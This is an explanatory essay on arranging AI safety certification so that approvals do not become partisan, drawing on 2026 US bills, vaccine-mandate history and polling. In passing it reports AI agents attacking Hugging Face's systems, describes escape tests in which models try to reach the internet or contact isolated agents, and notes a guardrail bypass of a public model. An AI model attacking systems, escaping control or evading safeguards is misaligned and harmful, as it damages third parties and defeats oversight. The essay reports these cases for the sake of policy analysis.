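# Keeping safety certification of AI systems out of partisan conflict

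## What certifying an AI model involves and how an approval becomes a party issue

Safety certification of an AI model is a formal finding by an authorized body that the model or its developer meets a stated safety standard. Governments have long required such findings for aircraft and medicines. In AI, the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because a model that can repair a bank's software may also be able to help someone break into the bank's systems. During 2026, Congress, the White House, several US states and the AI companies argued over who should test these models before release and who, if anyone, should be able to stop one. A technically sound answer may still fail politically. An approval settles little if one party's supporters trust it because their leaders back it and the other party's supporters distrust it for the same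 reason. The problem is how to arrange approvals so that citizens and politicians judge them by something other than party.

### One model from training to release

Suppose an American company that follows current practice has nearly finished training a fictional frontier model called Heron. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which the company trains and tests a model inside sandboxes (sealed computing environments); internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which customers get it. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It tightened these rules after July 2026, when its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company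 that hosts AI models. Testing of Heron would therefore start well before it went on sale.

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or unsafe behaviour before release. Heron's developer would do much of this testing, and it has an obvious interest in the result. Outside firms could do some, but the large AI companies can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The government could also test models through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department with $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Five developers (Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) give the department access to models before release, though The Next Web notes that this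 is voluntary and that CAISSI has no statutory authority.

Testers would look for three dangers listed in a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026): a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and the model's escape from its developer's control. Each needs a different kind of test.

Evaluators test a model's knowledge of weapons by asking it questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one such test from the neighbouring field of chemistry. DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, consists of 600 questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tried it on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly; the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, the models answered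 most of the questions that they themselves had classed as potentially dual-use. A similar test of Heron would have to record both how many questions it can answer correctly and how many it refuses to answer.

A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is harder to test with questions, because the danger lies in long chains of action. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an AI agent had booked the right flight, and so could miss a serious mistake along the way. Heron's evaluators would want a log of every step the model took inside a mock network. Escape tests assess the system containing the model as much as the model itself. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

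If Heron passed, its certificate would name the version tested, the standard, the tests, and the safeguards in place at the time. It would certify only that version 1.0, with its filters on, stayed below the stated limits in three areas on that date, not that Heron is safe. The certificate would be reliable only if the filters were hard to get around. In June 2026 the US government said that a partner had found a way around the guardrails of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model, and that this gave users Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

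If Heron failed, the developer could repair it and try again, release it to a few vetted customers, or withhold it, as OpenAI has done with GPT-6.1 Astra. Whether anyone else could force that choice depends on the law, and the current proposals differ over who has to act first. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026, would instead make the developer wait for a government review. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible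 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. A substantial modification would start a new review.

### Evaluation, certification and approval

Public debate often conflates evaluation, certification and approval. An evaluation produces a measurement, such as a score on DualChem. Certification is a verdict reached by comparing measurements with a standard. Approval is the decision to permit release, whether or not it is based on a certification. Before a measurement can lead to a verdict, someone has to decide how much danger is tolerable. That is a value judgement that testing alone cannot settle, which is one reason politicians want a say in it.

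The certifier, the body that gives the verdict, may be a public agency or a private firm. For example, California's SB 813, a 2026 law, has the state designate private evaluators called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

A government can approve an AI model without any visible certification. When the Commerce Department let Fable 5 back onto the market on 30 June 2026, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. His post, as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, mentions alignment across the government and American leadership in AI but no safety standard. The administration completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders could not know what passing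 it would mean.

### Three routes to an approval

A legislature can vote on whether AI systems may be released. Members of Congress have proposed doing this for a whole class of systems, though nobody there seriously proposes a vote on each new model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of systems that meet its definition of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A vote carries democratic authority and puts every member on record, but it is slow. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, and a president can veto what passes.

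The executive can decide instead. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it lifted the order less than three weeks later. No legislature could have imposed or lifted it that quickly. But the government may keep its reasons secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that needs discretion and secrecy.

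The remaining route is delegated certification, in which a legislature gives an expert body authority in advance to certify models. Legislators vote once, on the standard and the procedure, before anyone knows whose model will come up. Specialists then decide Heron's case. Critics can object that this lets unelected specialists judge how much danger is tolerable. Supporters can answer that the legislature has already made the broad judgement in the statute, which it can change.

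Actual bills mix the routes. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill delegates the work by statute, but to an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with co-sponsors from both parties, Congress would give the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, the power to suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk." It therefore helps to classify a proposal by who would sign the decision on Heron.

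As of early December 2026, US federal law does not require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. *United States*, Tam's late-November survey of frontier AI rules, finds that the federal government relies on voluntary safeguards and that bills for mandatory ones have not become law. The June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government early access but expressly disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. The newest federal step is also voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Congress is still negotiating its annual defence bill, which could include AI provisions, but the reported dispute is over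 chip exports. Even without an approval requirement, developers are not wholly free, as the June export-control order showed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a scheme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that do not comply.

### Ordinary disagreement and party identity

A voter who thinks 30 days is too short for a review of Heron, but would drop the objection on learning that the testers need only 20, has an ordinary disagreement about policy. A partisan identity issue is one where a person's answer signals which party or group they belong to. New test results change few people's minds on such an issue, because people answer partly to show friends and neighbours whose side they are on. They are using identity-protective reasoning, which means judging evidence in a way that keeps them in line with their group. This is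 not necessarily foolish, because one citizen's opinion of Heron will not affect whether it reaches the market, while an opinion that offends everyone at work or at church can damage that person's relationships the same day.

The usual first measure is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of each party's supporters who give a particular answer. If 70% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans want mandatory testing, the gap is 10 points. A gap alone does not prove that party identity is shaping the answers, since the parties may differ over federal regulation in general.

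American politics in late 2026 has examples of both kinds of dispute. Whether testing should be mandatory still looks like an ordinary disagreement in Congress, where the Gottheimer–Lawler bill has a sponsor from each party and more than two dozen House members have joined a cross-party AI safety caucus. The dispute over the technology's name is of the other kind. President Trump has ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in November he said that the securities regulator would soon make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, responded that he would "immediately disregard" anything said by a person who backed the phrase, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over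 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. The choice of word doesn't affect how safe a model is, but listeners can use it to judge which side a speaker is on. Kinzinger's response is only one remark, and because he is a Republican critic of the president, it reflects a division over Trump rather than a neat split between the parties.

Issues rarely start out as signs of party loyalty. If Heron's release went to a vote on the House floor, party leaders would argue about it in public, and a voter who has never heard of a sandbox would learn her party's position. Advocates whom people already associate with one party would then take it up. Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence and Trump for self-policing by companies, and most Americans could guess from those two names which side they are supposed to take. Finally, every member would have to vote yes or no, and reporters, donors and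 constituents would ask everyone else to choose too. If an expert body issued the same verdict in a technical report, far fewer people would hear of it, and those who did would not associate it with a party. The two vaccines compared in the next section reached the public by routes that differed in much the same way.

Some of these conditions already exist for AI. In one exit poll after the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though the question did not separate model safety from electricity bills. Democrats won both chambers, while the administration, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, has opposed binding safety mandates. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, may advance a reworked FRONTIER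 Act without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. That would turn a prominent bipartisan bill into one party's bill, but it would not show that voters had divided along party lines on the issue.

### Insulation, capture and durability

Insulation means rules that make it hard for politicians to dictate individual certification decisions. A common one is for-cause removal protection, which allows an official to be removed only for stated misconduct or neglect. CAISSI seems to have had little insulation. In April 2026 its director left within days of being hired. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's connection to the White House had since grown closer, and that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers welcome this because they think a unit close to the president may get more money and attention.

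Capture is control of a certifier by the industry it judges or by a political faction. Insulation from politicians does not prevent capture by industry, and the Interstate Commerce Commission is the classic American example. Congress created it in 1887 to regulate the railways. Its members served fixed terms, no party could hold more than three of the five seats, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington nevertheless argued that the commission had come to depend on the railways for political support and favoured them over truck and barge operators. Scholars dispute how complete the capture was. Capture can happen this way because a commission that politicians leave alone still meets most often with the companies it regulates. Heron's certifier would face similar pressure if it relied on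 the developer's goodwill for access to the model.

An arrangement is durable if it survives and keeps its function after the people who created it lose power. An office can survive without keeping its function. CAISSI dates from the Biden administration and has survived a change of president and a change of name. It still does technical work, including DualChem. But by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. A certifier in that condition could still test Heron, but the public would have no way to learn the results.

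## Why the route matters: two vaccines approved in different ways

The main evidence that the route of an approval affects its politics comes from two vaccines. Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV in the cervix. In the 1990s American states began to require the hepatitis B vaccine for schoolchildren, and few people outside public health paid attention. In 2006 and 2007 politicians in about half the states tried to do the same with the HPV vaccine. Their attempts started a national argument about teenage sex, parents' rights and drug-company money, and almost all of them failed.

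Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, attribute much of the difference to the route each vaccine took. They say health boards added the hepatitis B vaccine to the lists of vaccines required for school, using authority that legislatures had delegated long before, while the maker of the HPV vaccine took it to the legislatures, where it became a partisan fight. If they are right, a frontier model like Heron would get a calmer hearing from an expert body than on the House floor. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out several other explanations, and some of its history is wrong.

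### From the laboratory to the school list

An American school can require a vaccine only after three decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether the vaccine is safe and effective. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on the advice of an expert committee, recommends who should get it. Each state then decides whether children need it to enrol. Many legislatures handed that last decision to health officials decades ago. Under Connecticut's statute, which Kahan and Landrum call typical, the commissioner of public health sets the immunisation standard using the schedules of the CDC's committee and two medical associations, so legislators do not have to vote on each new vaccine.

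Hepatitis B vaccination moved through these stages slowly. The FDA approved a vaccine in 1981. In 1991 the federal government urged states to vaccinate young children, and in the autumn of 1994 the CDC's advisers recommended the shots for 11- and 12-year-olds who had missed them, according to Portner's *Mass. To Require Immunization for Hepatitis B in 1996* (1994). The table in Immunize.org's *Hepatitis B Vaccine Requirements for Childcare and School (Kg–Gr 12)* (2023) shows a requirement in every state but Alabama. For 46 of those 49 states, the earliest date listed is between 1993 and 2002.

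The HPV vaccine moved much faster. Merck, which makes the vaccine Gardasil, applied for fast-track review, which the FDA reserves for treatments of serious diseases. The disease in this case was cervical cancer, so the June 2006 approval covered only women and girls. The CDC soon recommended the vaccine for girls of 11 and 12, because it does no good once a person has caught the virus. Merck then paid for a campaign to have state legislatures require it for school. Part of the money went to Women in Government, a group whose causes included sex education and opposition to restrictions on abortion. Religious conservatives had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine if nobody made it compulsory, but now they had both a mandate and a familiar opponent to fight.

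Kahan (2013) argues in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that Merck hurried because it wanted to dominate the market before GlaxoSmithKline could release its rival vaccine, Cervarix. Without the fast track, he says, the FDA would have approved both vaccines for both sexes just three years later, and insurance and public programmes would have made them available without any mandate.

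In February 2007 Governor Rick Perry of Texas, a Republican with a strong following among religious conservatives, issued an executive order making his state the first to require the HPV vaccine. His support might have calmed the opposition, but reporters soon found that Merck had contributed to his campaign. Kahan and Landrum call the contributions large; Merck's political action committee had given him $21,000 by the time of the order. A contribution does not prove that he acted because of it, but the reports still hurt his effort. Less than three weeks after he signed the order, Merck stopped lobbying for mandates. The legislature later overturned the order before anyone had received a shot under it, and Perry dropped his pledge to veto the repeal.

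Elsewhere, most of the bills failed. *HPV Vaccination Mandates* (Colgrove, Abiola and Mello, 2010) counts proposals in 24 states during 2006 and 2007, and legislators adopted two of them. Colgrove's conference abstract, *School Mandates for HPV Vaccination* (2010), gives 41 states, so the number of attempts is uncertain. New Mexico's legislature passed a mandate, but the governor vetoed it. Virginia's became law after Merck agreed to open a Gardasil plant in the state, and Washington, DC, also passed one. The Virginia and DC mandates had "broad, vaccine-specific exemption procedures", according to researchers quoted in Healio (2015).

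Kahan compared the outcomes in 2013. About 90% of children had received the hepatitis B vaccine during the years when legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine, but only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series. The HPV figures were slightly out of date. CDC data for 2013 put completion at 38% for girls and 14% for boys, according to DrBicuspid's *Study: Few U.S. states require HPV vaccine*. The gap overstates how much the approval route can explain, because by 2013 nearly every state had required the hepatitis B vaccine for years, and doctors gave it mostly to infants. The HPV vaccine was seven years old, was required in two places, and had not been approved for boys until 2009.

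A fairer comparison gives each vaccine the same amount of time. Jason Schwartz, a public health researcher at Yale, and a co-author counted the school requirements in force eight years after the CDC's advisers had recommended each vaccine. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 36 states and Washington, DC, required the hepatitis B vaccine, 21 states required the meningococcal vaccine, and one state and DC required the HPV vaccine. Like the HPV vaccine, the meningococcal vaccine is meant mainly for adolescents, but it has nothing to do with sex. Its large lag behind hepatitis B suggests that states are slower to act on vaccines for that age group, but this doesn't explain why far fewer states required the HPV vaccine than the meningococcal one.

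The bad political start slowed HPV vaccination, but coverage has since climbed. Half of 13-year-olds were up to date in 2022, according to Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist's *Study Finds School Entry Requirements Linked to Increased HPV Vaccination Rates* (2024). According to more recent national figures, 78% of adolescents have started the series and 63% have finished it. Finishing is easier now because the CDC recommends two doses at that age instead of three. Most of the rise came without mandates, which in 2024 existed only in Hawaii, Rhode Island, Virginia, Puerto Rico and Washington, DC.

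### Why parents might care who decides

Few parents can evaluate a vaccine trial, so they find out what experts think, mostly through people they trust, such as a cousin who is a nurse, a friend from church, or the family's paediatrician. This usually works even in a politically divided country. Families may choose doctors who share their politics, but conservative and liberal doctors have learned the same medicine and recommend the same shots. Kahan and Landrum think most parents came to accept the hepatitis B vaccine this way, and would have accepted Gardasil the same way if they had first heard of it in a doctor's office rather than on the news.

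Identity-protective reasoning disrupts this. A mother whose friends have come to see the vaccine as the other side's cause has a motive, usually an unconscious one, to find the evidence against it more convincing. She may also judge her doctor by his opinion of the vaccine instead of asking for his advice about it. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2013), Kahan's research group imagines a friend's reaction to a paediatrician who recommends the shot: "Honey, you need to get a new doctor!"

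According to Kahan and Landrum, the people who understand science best are often the most divided on issues like this, because their skill at reasoning also helps them find reasons for what they already believe. Education therefore offers little protection, and more information may make matters worse. It would help more to keep the issue from becoming identified with a particular group in the first place. Leaving the decision to a health board can help do this, because interest groups have little chance of swaying the board and so have less reason to draw the public's attention to its decisions than to a bill.

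### Two experiments on visible conflict

In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010), Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested the psychological half of this theory on 1,538 American adults. They sorted people by values rather than by party, using two scales. The first, from hierarchical to egalitarian, measured roughly whether people thought society should keep traditional roles and ranks. The second, from individualist to communitarian, measured whether they thought people should look after themselves or be able to rely on the community. The researchers expected the widest split between hierarchical individualists, who might think the mandate condoned teenage sex and intruded on the family, and egalitarian communitarians, who would have neither objection.

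Everyone answered seven questions about the vaccine, which the researchers combined into a four-point score, with higher scores meaning more perceived risk and less perceived benefit. In April 2007, 254 people answered after reading only a sentence saying that experts disagreed. Another 252 first read short arguments for and against vaccinating all girls. In August, a further 1,032 people read the same two arguments, each attributed to a professor shown with a photograph and a list of books. The researchers had invented four such professors, all white men, one for each combination of values. One, credited with *The War on American Manhood*, was plainly a hierarchical individualist, and another, credited with *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*, was plainly an egalitarian communitarian. The researchers randomly assigned which two professors each participant saw and which side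 each professor took.

To measure whom a participant resembled more, the researchers treated the two scales as the axes of a map. For a participant at the point (h, i) and a professor at (h′, i′), the distance between them is √((h − h′)² + (i − i′)²). They took the participant's distance from the professor who favoured the vaccine and subtracted the distance from the professor who opposed it. The result, which they called cultural affinity, is high when the opponent is the more like-minded of the two. With the participant's own values held constant, each extra point of affinity raised perceived risk by 0.19 points. The regression gives these estimates for people who lean moderately towards each outlook:

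| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Like-minded professor takes the side the reader already leans towards | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both professors equally like-minded | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Like-minded professor takes the opposite side | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

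The two groups disagreed more after they received balanced information, and more still when the experts took the sides one would expect. When the experts swapped sides, the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Kahan and colleagues do not recommend arranging such swaps, because an audience that suspects staging will trust the message less. They think something like this happened in Texas, where a conservative governor's support looked like a breakthrough until news of Merck's money came out. They prefer a debate in which people with varied values speak on both sides, as in the fourth row of the table.

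The effects are modest. In the part with professors, values and affinity together explained 7% of the variation in people's scores. That part also ran four months after the rest, with different participants, so the rise from 0.57 to 0.83 is less certain than the differences within each part. Reading the arguments also made both groups warier, and the average score rose from 2.31 to 2.81, a bigger change than the 0.41 by which the gap widened.

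The first row of the table doesn't fit the theory about routes well. Before they read anything, people with opposite values differed by 0.16 on a four-point scale. They answered in April 2007, two months after Perry's order, when the fight over mandates had been in the news for months. If that fight had already made the vaccine a marker of identity for ordinary Americans, the gap should have been large.

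Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues (2010), in *Controversy Undermines Support For State Mandates On The Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, tested the effect of news about controversy. In the summer of 2009, when HPV was seldom in the news, 598 American adults read one of two invented news briefs about a law to require the vaccine for schoolgirls. The briefs differed only in the headline and the closing sentences. In one, politicians and medical experts supported the law, and in the other they disagreed about it for reasons the brief did not give. Of the people who read about agreement, 37.3% supported the requirement, compared with 22.8% of those who read about conflict. Opinions of vaccines in general were the same in both groups.

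Both briefs described legislation. Support was 14.5 points higher when politicians and doctors agreed, so a mandate will not necessarily fail just because a legislature considers it, and a health board whose doctors quarrelled in public might do no better than a legislature. Nobody read a neutral brief, so agreement may have raised support as much as conflict lowered it. Gollust and colleagues also note that they could not separate the effect of politicians' opposition from that of doctors' opposition. Nor did they compare Democrats with Republicans, and support can fall equally in both parties without changing the gap between them.

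Both teams' experiments make it likely that visible conflict changes what people think of a vaccine. But neither team varied the approval route, so the experiments do not test whether legislatures produce more visible conflict than health boards. Kahan and Landrum have to rely on history for that claim.

### What else differed between the vaccines

Some states required the hepatitis B vaccine by passing laws. Portner reported that New York had enacted one in the summer of 1994, a few months before health officials in Massachusetts reached the same result by regulation. In New Hampshire, the vaccine is on a list in state law, according to Citizens Count's *Vaccinations*. Kahan cites Immunize.org's list as evidence that public health administrators made the vaccine mandatory, but the 2023 edition gives only the date of each requirement, not who imposed it. *Barriers and facilitators to HPV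 vaccination of young women in high-income countries*, a review of earlier research, reports that state legislatures, not administrators, settle most questions about school mandates. The public accepted the hepatitis B laws of the 1990s about as quietly as the regulations, so legislating did not by itself cause a fight.

Kahan and Landrum also date the FDA's approval of the hepatitis B vaccine to the late 1990s, more than 15 years too late. This error hides a difference between the two cases. Doctors had been using the hepatitis B vaccine for over a decade before states began to require it for school, whereas Michigan legislators introduced the first HPV mandate bill three months after Gardasil's approval. Parents who complained in 2007 that the HPV vaccine was too new had a reasonable objection that did not apply to the hepatitis B vaccine when states began requiring it. Colgrove and colleagues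 list newness among the obstacles to the HPV mandates, along with sexual transmission, the manufacturer's involvement and antivaccination activism.

Approval for girls only is another rival explanation. Kahan and Landrum present it as one of several choices by Merck that worked together. It probably made the fight worse, because a shot only for adolescent girls, against a sexually transmitted virus, was bound to attract headlines about promiscuity. But the restriction came from Merck's application and the FDA's decision, before any state had acted, so a health board would have faced the same restriction.

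Age may matter just as much. Virginia, one of the few places that later legislated on HPV, required the hepatitis B vaccine for child care and elementary school from 1994 but for middle school only from 2001. Parents can vaccinate a toddler without having to think about the child's sex life. Hepatitis B can also pass from mother to baby at birth, so doctors had a reason to recommend the vaccine that had nothing to do with teenagers. In an interview in Fred Hutch's *HPV vaccines work* (2015), Denise Galloway, a virologist who helped establish that HPV causes cancer, blames resistance to the HPV vaccine on its association with sex, even though hepatitis B ought to belong in the same category.

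Price explains less. The New Atlantis' *Looking Ahead* puts the cost of a full course of Gardasil at $360. That must have deterred some families, but a federal programme supplied the vaccine free to eligible poor children. A high price also gives religious conservatives no more reason to object than anyone else.

Merck's lobbying is harder to separate from the route, because it took place in the legislatures. The funding offended even people on the company's own side. *Merck's Murky Dealings*, from CorpWatch, an outlet critical of corporations, reports that a former state ethics director named Canavan resigned from Women in Government in March 2007 after learning that the group had taken Merck's money. A company can lobby a health board too, but board members do not run for office, so there are no campaigns to contribute to and a scandal like the one in Texas is less likely.

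Another possibility is that the controversy came first and drew the legislators in. Kahan and Landrum's own examples of press coverage include a *Time* article about the "promiscuity vaccine" from June 2006, about three months before the Michigan bill, so people were already arguing when the legislatures took up the subject. But religious groups had promised not to oppose a voluntary vaccine, which suggests that the argument could have stayed small.

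Organised opposition to childhood vaccines was also stronger in 2006 than in the early 1990s. The hepatitis B vaccine had entered schools quietly, but it too became a political issue. Activists were attacking it by 2006, and in 2025 federal officials reversed the advice to give it to every newborn.

### Rhode Island takes the administrative route

Rhode Island offers a partial test, because it handled the disputed HPV vaccine through the route that had worked for the hepatitis B vaccine. From August 2015, its health department required the HPV vaccine for all seventh-graders, boys and girls. Kahan and Landrum mention this as an example of the typical administrative process, but it did not happen quietly.

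The department gave notice of the rule in December 2013 and held a hearing the next month (Reynolds, 2015, *R.I. Center for Prosperity & Freedom rails against 'regulatory fiat'*). The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected strongly, and the department responded to criticism by delaying the start by a year. In the summer of 2015, a free-market think tank began a campaign against the rule. Protesters with signs made up most of the audience at some of the department's information meetings, and a Republican state representative promised a bill to "put the power back in parents' hands" (Larrabee, 2015, *Rhode Island move to mandate HPV vaccine in schools faces criticism*). Legislators later introduced four bills to limit the state's authority over vaccination or restore exemptions (Warwick Beacon, *Opposition to HPV vaccine mandate continues*).

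The think tank objected mainly to how the rule was made, calling it "regulatory fiat" imposed without public debate or a vote by elected representatives. Opponents of a statute cannot make this complaint. Reynolds checked the think tank's claim for PolitiFact and rated it half true. The legislature had not voted on this vaccine, but it had given the health director the power to make such rules, and the public hearing had led to the delay.

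The rule was nevertheless still in force in 2024. The health department estimated that almost three-quarters of seventh-graders had received a first dose by the first day of school, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Concerns remain after R.I. HPV vaccination mandate* (2015). The route explains only part of this. The ACLU of Rhode Island noted that the state led the nation in HPV vaccination before it had a mandate. Parents could also refuse easily. The health director told them that a philosophical objection would qualify for the religious exemption, and Schwartz, who had counted the states' requirements, said that a policy with such liberal exemptions was not really a mandate. By 2015, the vaccine was also nine years old and was given to boys as well as girls, which weakened two of the old objections.

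The opponents also did not divide neatly by party, since a civil liberties group and a free-market think tank objected to the same rule. The places that legislated do not provide a clean contrast either. Washington, DC, and Virginia had both passed HPV vaccine laws for girls that let parents opt out. In 2014, DC ranked second in the country for the share of teenage girls who had started the vaccine series, while Virginia ranked 28th, according to *Preventing Cervical Cancer in the United States*.

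### From school vaccines to frontier models

In the HPV story, the FDA's approval of Gardasil is the decision most like a certificate for Heron. The school mandate came later and put pressure on parents to use a product that the FDA had already found safe. Religious groups did not object to the approval. Even the most disputed vaccine of its decade got its safety finding from a delegated expert body without a party fight, which is better evidence for delegated certification than anything that happened at the health boards. This evidence applies to AI only in part. A certificate for Heron would not make anyone use the model, but people who never use it could still suffer if someone used it to attack their hospital's computers, and they could not opt out of that risk the way parents could opt out of the mandate.

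The FDA granted fast-track review for women only, a decision that was defensible on medical grounds but shaped what followed. Kahan points out that neither the FDA nor the CDC had any process for considering how its procedures would affect what the public heard. Heron's certifier would face similar choices. If it reviewed one company's model in half the usual time, or cleared a model only for defence contractors, it might have sound technical reasons and still give one party a grievance.

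In Kahan and Landrum's account, health boards kept the vaccine out of the news, and then paediatricians persuaded the parents. AI has no equivalent of the paediatrician. An expert body might keep Heron's approval out of the headlines, but citizens who did hear of it would have to rely on politicians, journalists and the AI companies to tell them whether to trust the result. Keeping the decision quiet may also be impossible for a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

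The health boards also already existed, and officials only had to add hepatitis B to a list that included measles and mumps. An AI certifier with the power to block a release would need a new federal statute, so its supporters cannot avoid a legislative fight entirely, and they will have to be careful about sponsors. One draft bill already comes from Anthropic, and the Texas episode suggests that a company's support for a rule does the most harm when the public learns of it from reporters.

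There are only two vaccines to compare, and they differed in age group, sex, newness and decade as well as in route, so nobody can say how much of the trouble a health board would have prevented. The hepatitis B case does show that Americans can accept a politically awkward health requirement without dividing over it. To isolate the effect of the route, researchers could describe the same test results for a model like Heron to several randomly assigned groups, changing only whether an expert agency, Congress or the president had approved it. If Democrats' and Republicans' answers were clearly closer together when the agency had approved it, the case for delegation would no longer have to rest on vaccines.

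## Measuring whether AI safety approval is already a party issue

Until someone runs an experiment like that, a designer has to use polls, votes and campaign money to judge how much party already shapes opinion on approving AI models. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Majorities in both parties want the government to review models before release, and the difference between the parties is modest. Trust in the government that would do the reviewing is less stable, because the party that trusts it more switched when the presidency changed hands.

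### Four separate questions

A voter can worry about AI, want Heron tested, distrust the current administration to test it, and still admire the company that built it. A headline about "bipartisan concern" covers only the first of these. A designer needs to know the partisan gap separately for general concern about AI, support for review before release, trust in the government as regulator, and views of particular companies.

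The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, asked the most direct question about review. According to Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, it asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 whether they would support the government setting up a "formal review process" for the most advanced models to go through before general release. Other pollsters have less of a stake in the answer. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports interviews with 1,002 registered voters, conducted jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm on 15–18 May 2026. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

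The non-partisan Pew Research Center has asked about the other subjects. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) uses Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares answers from 2024 with those from a survey of 17–23 February 2026. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of it, while AIPI reports independents separately, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

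| Answer counted | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support formal review before release | AIPI, June 2026, in Miami Herald | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | Fox News, May 2026, in Balara | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March 2026, in ScienceBlog | 77% | 53% | 24 |
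| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025, in Anderson and Bishop | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, 2024 | 54% | 70% | 16 |
| The same question | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, 2024 | 59% | 60% | 1 |
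| The same question | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |

### Support for review before release

AIPI's gap is 76 − 64 = 12 points. The poll's stated margin of error, 4.2 points, applies to the whole sample, and the margin on a difference between two parts of the sample is larger. If about 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans took part, the standard formula gives

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 350 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 350) ≈ 0.067,

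or 6.7 points. That assumes a simple random sample. AIPI's stated margin is about 1.36 times what a simple random sample of 1,007 would give, and stretching 6.7 by the same factor gives about 9. The true gap could therefore be anything from 3 to 21 points, and a later poll that found 16 would not prove that the parties had moved apart.

AIPI finished its interviews the day before the Commerce Department issued the order that took Fable 5 off the market, so people answered before they had seen the government block a well-known model.

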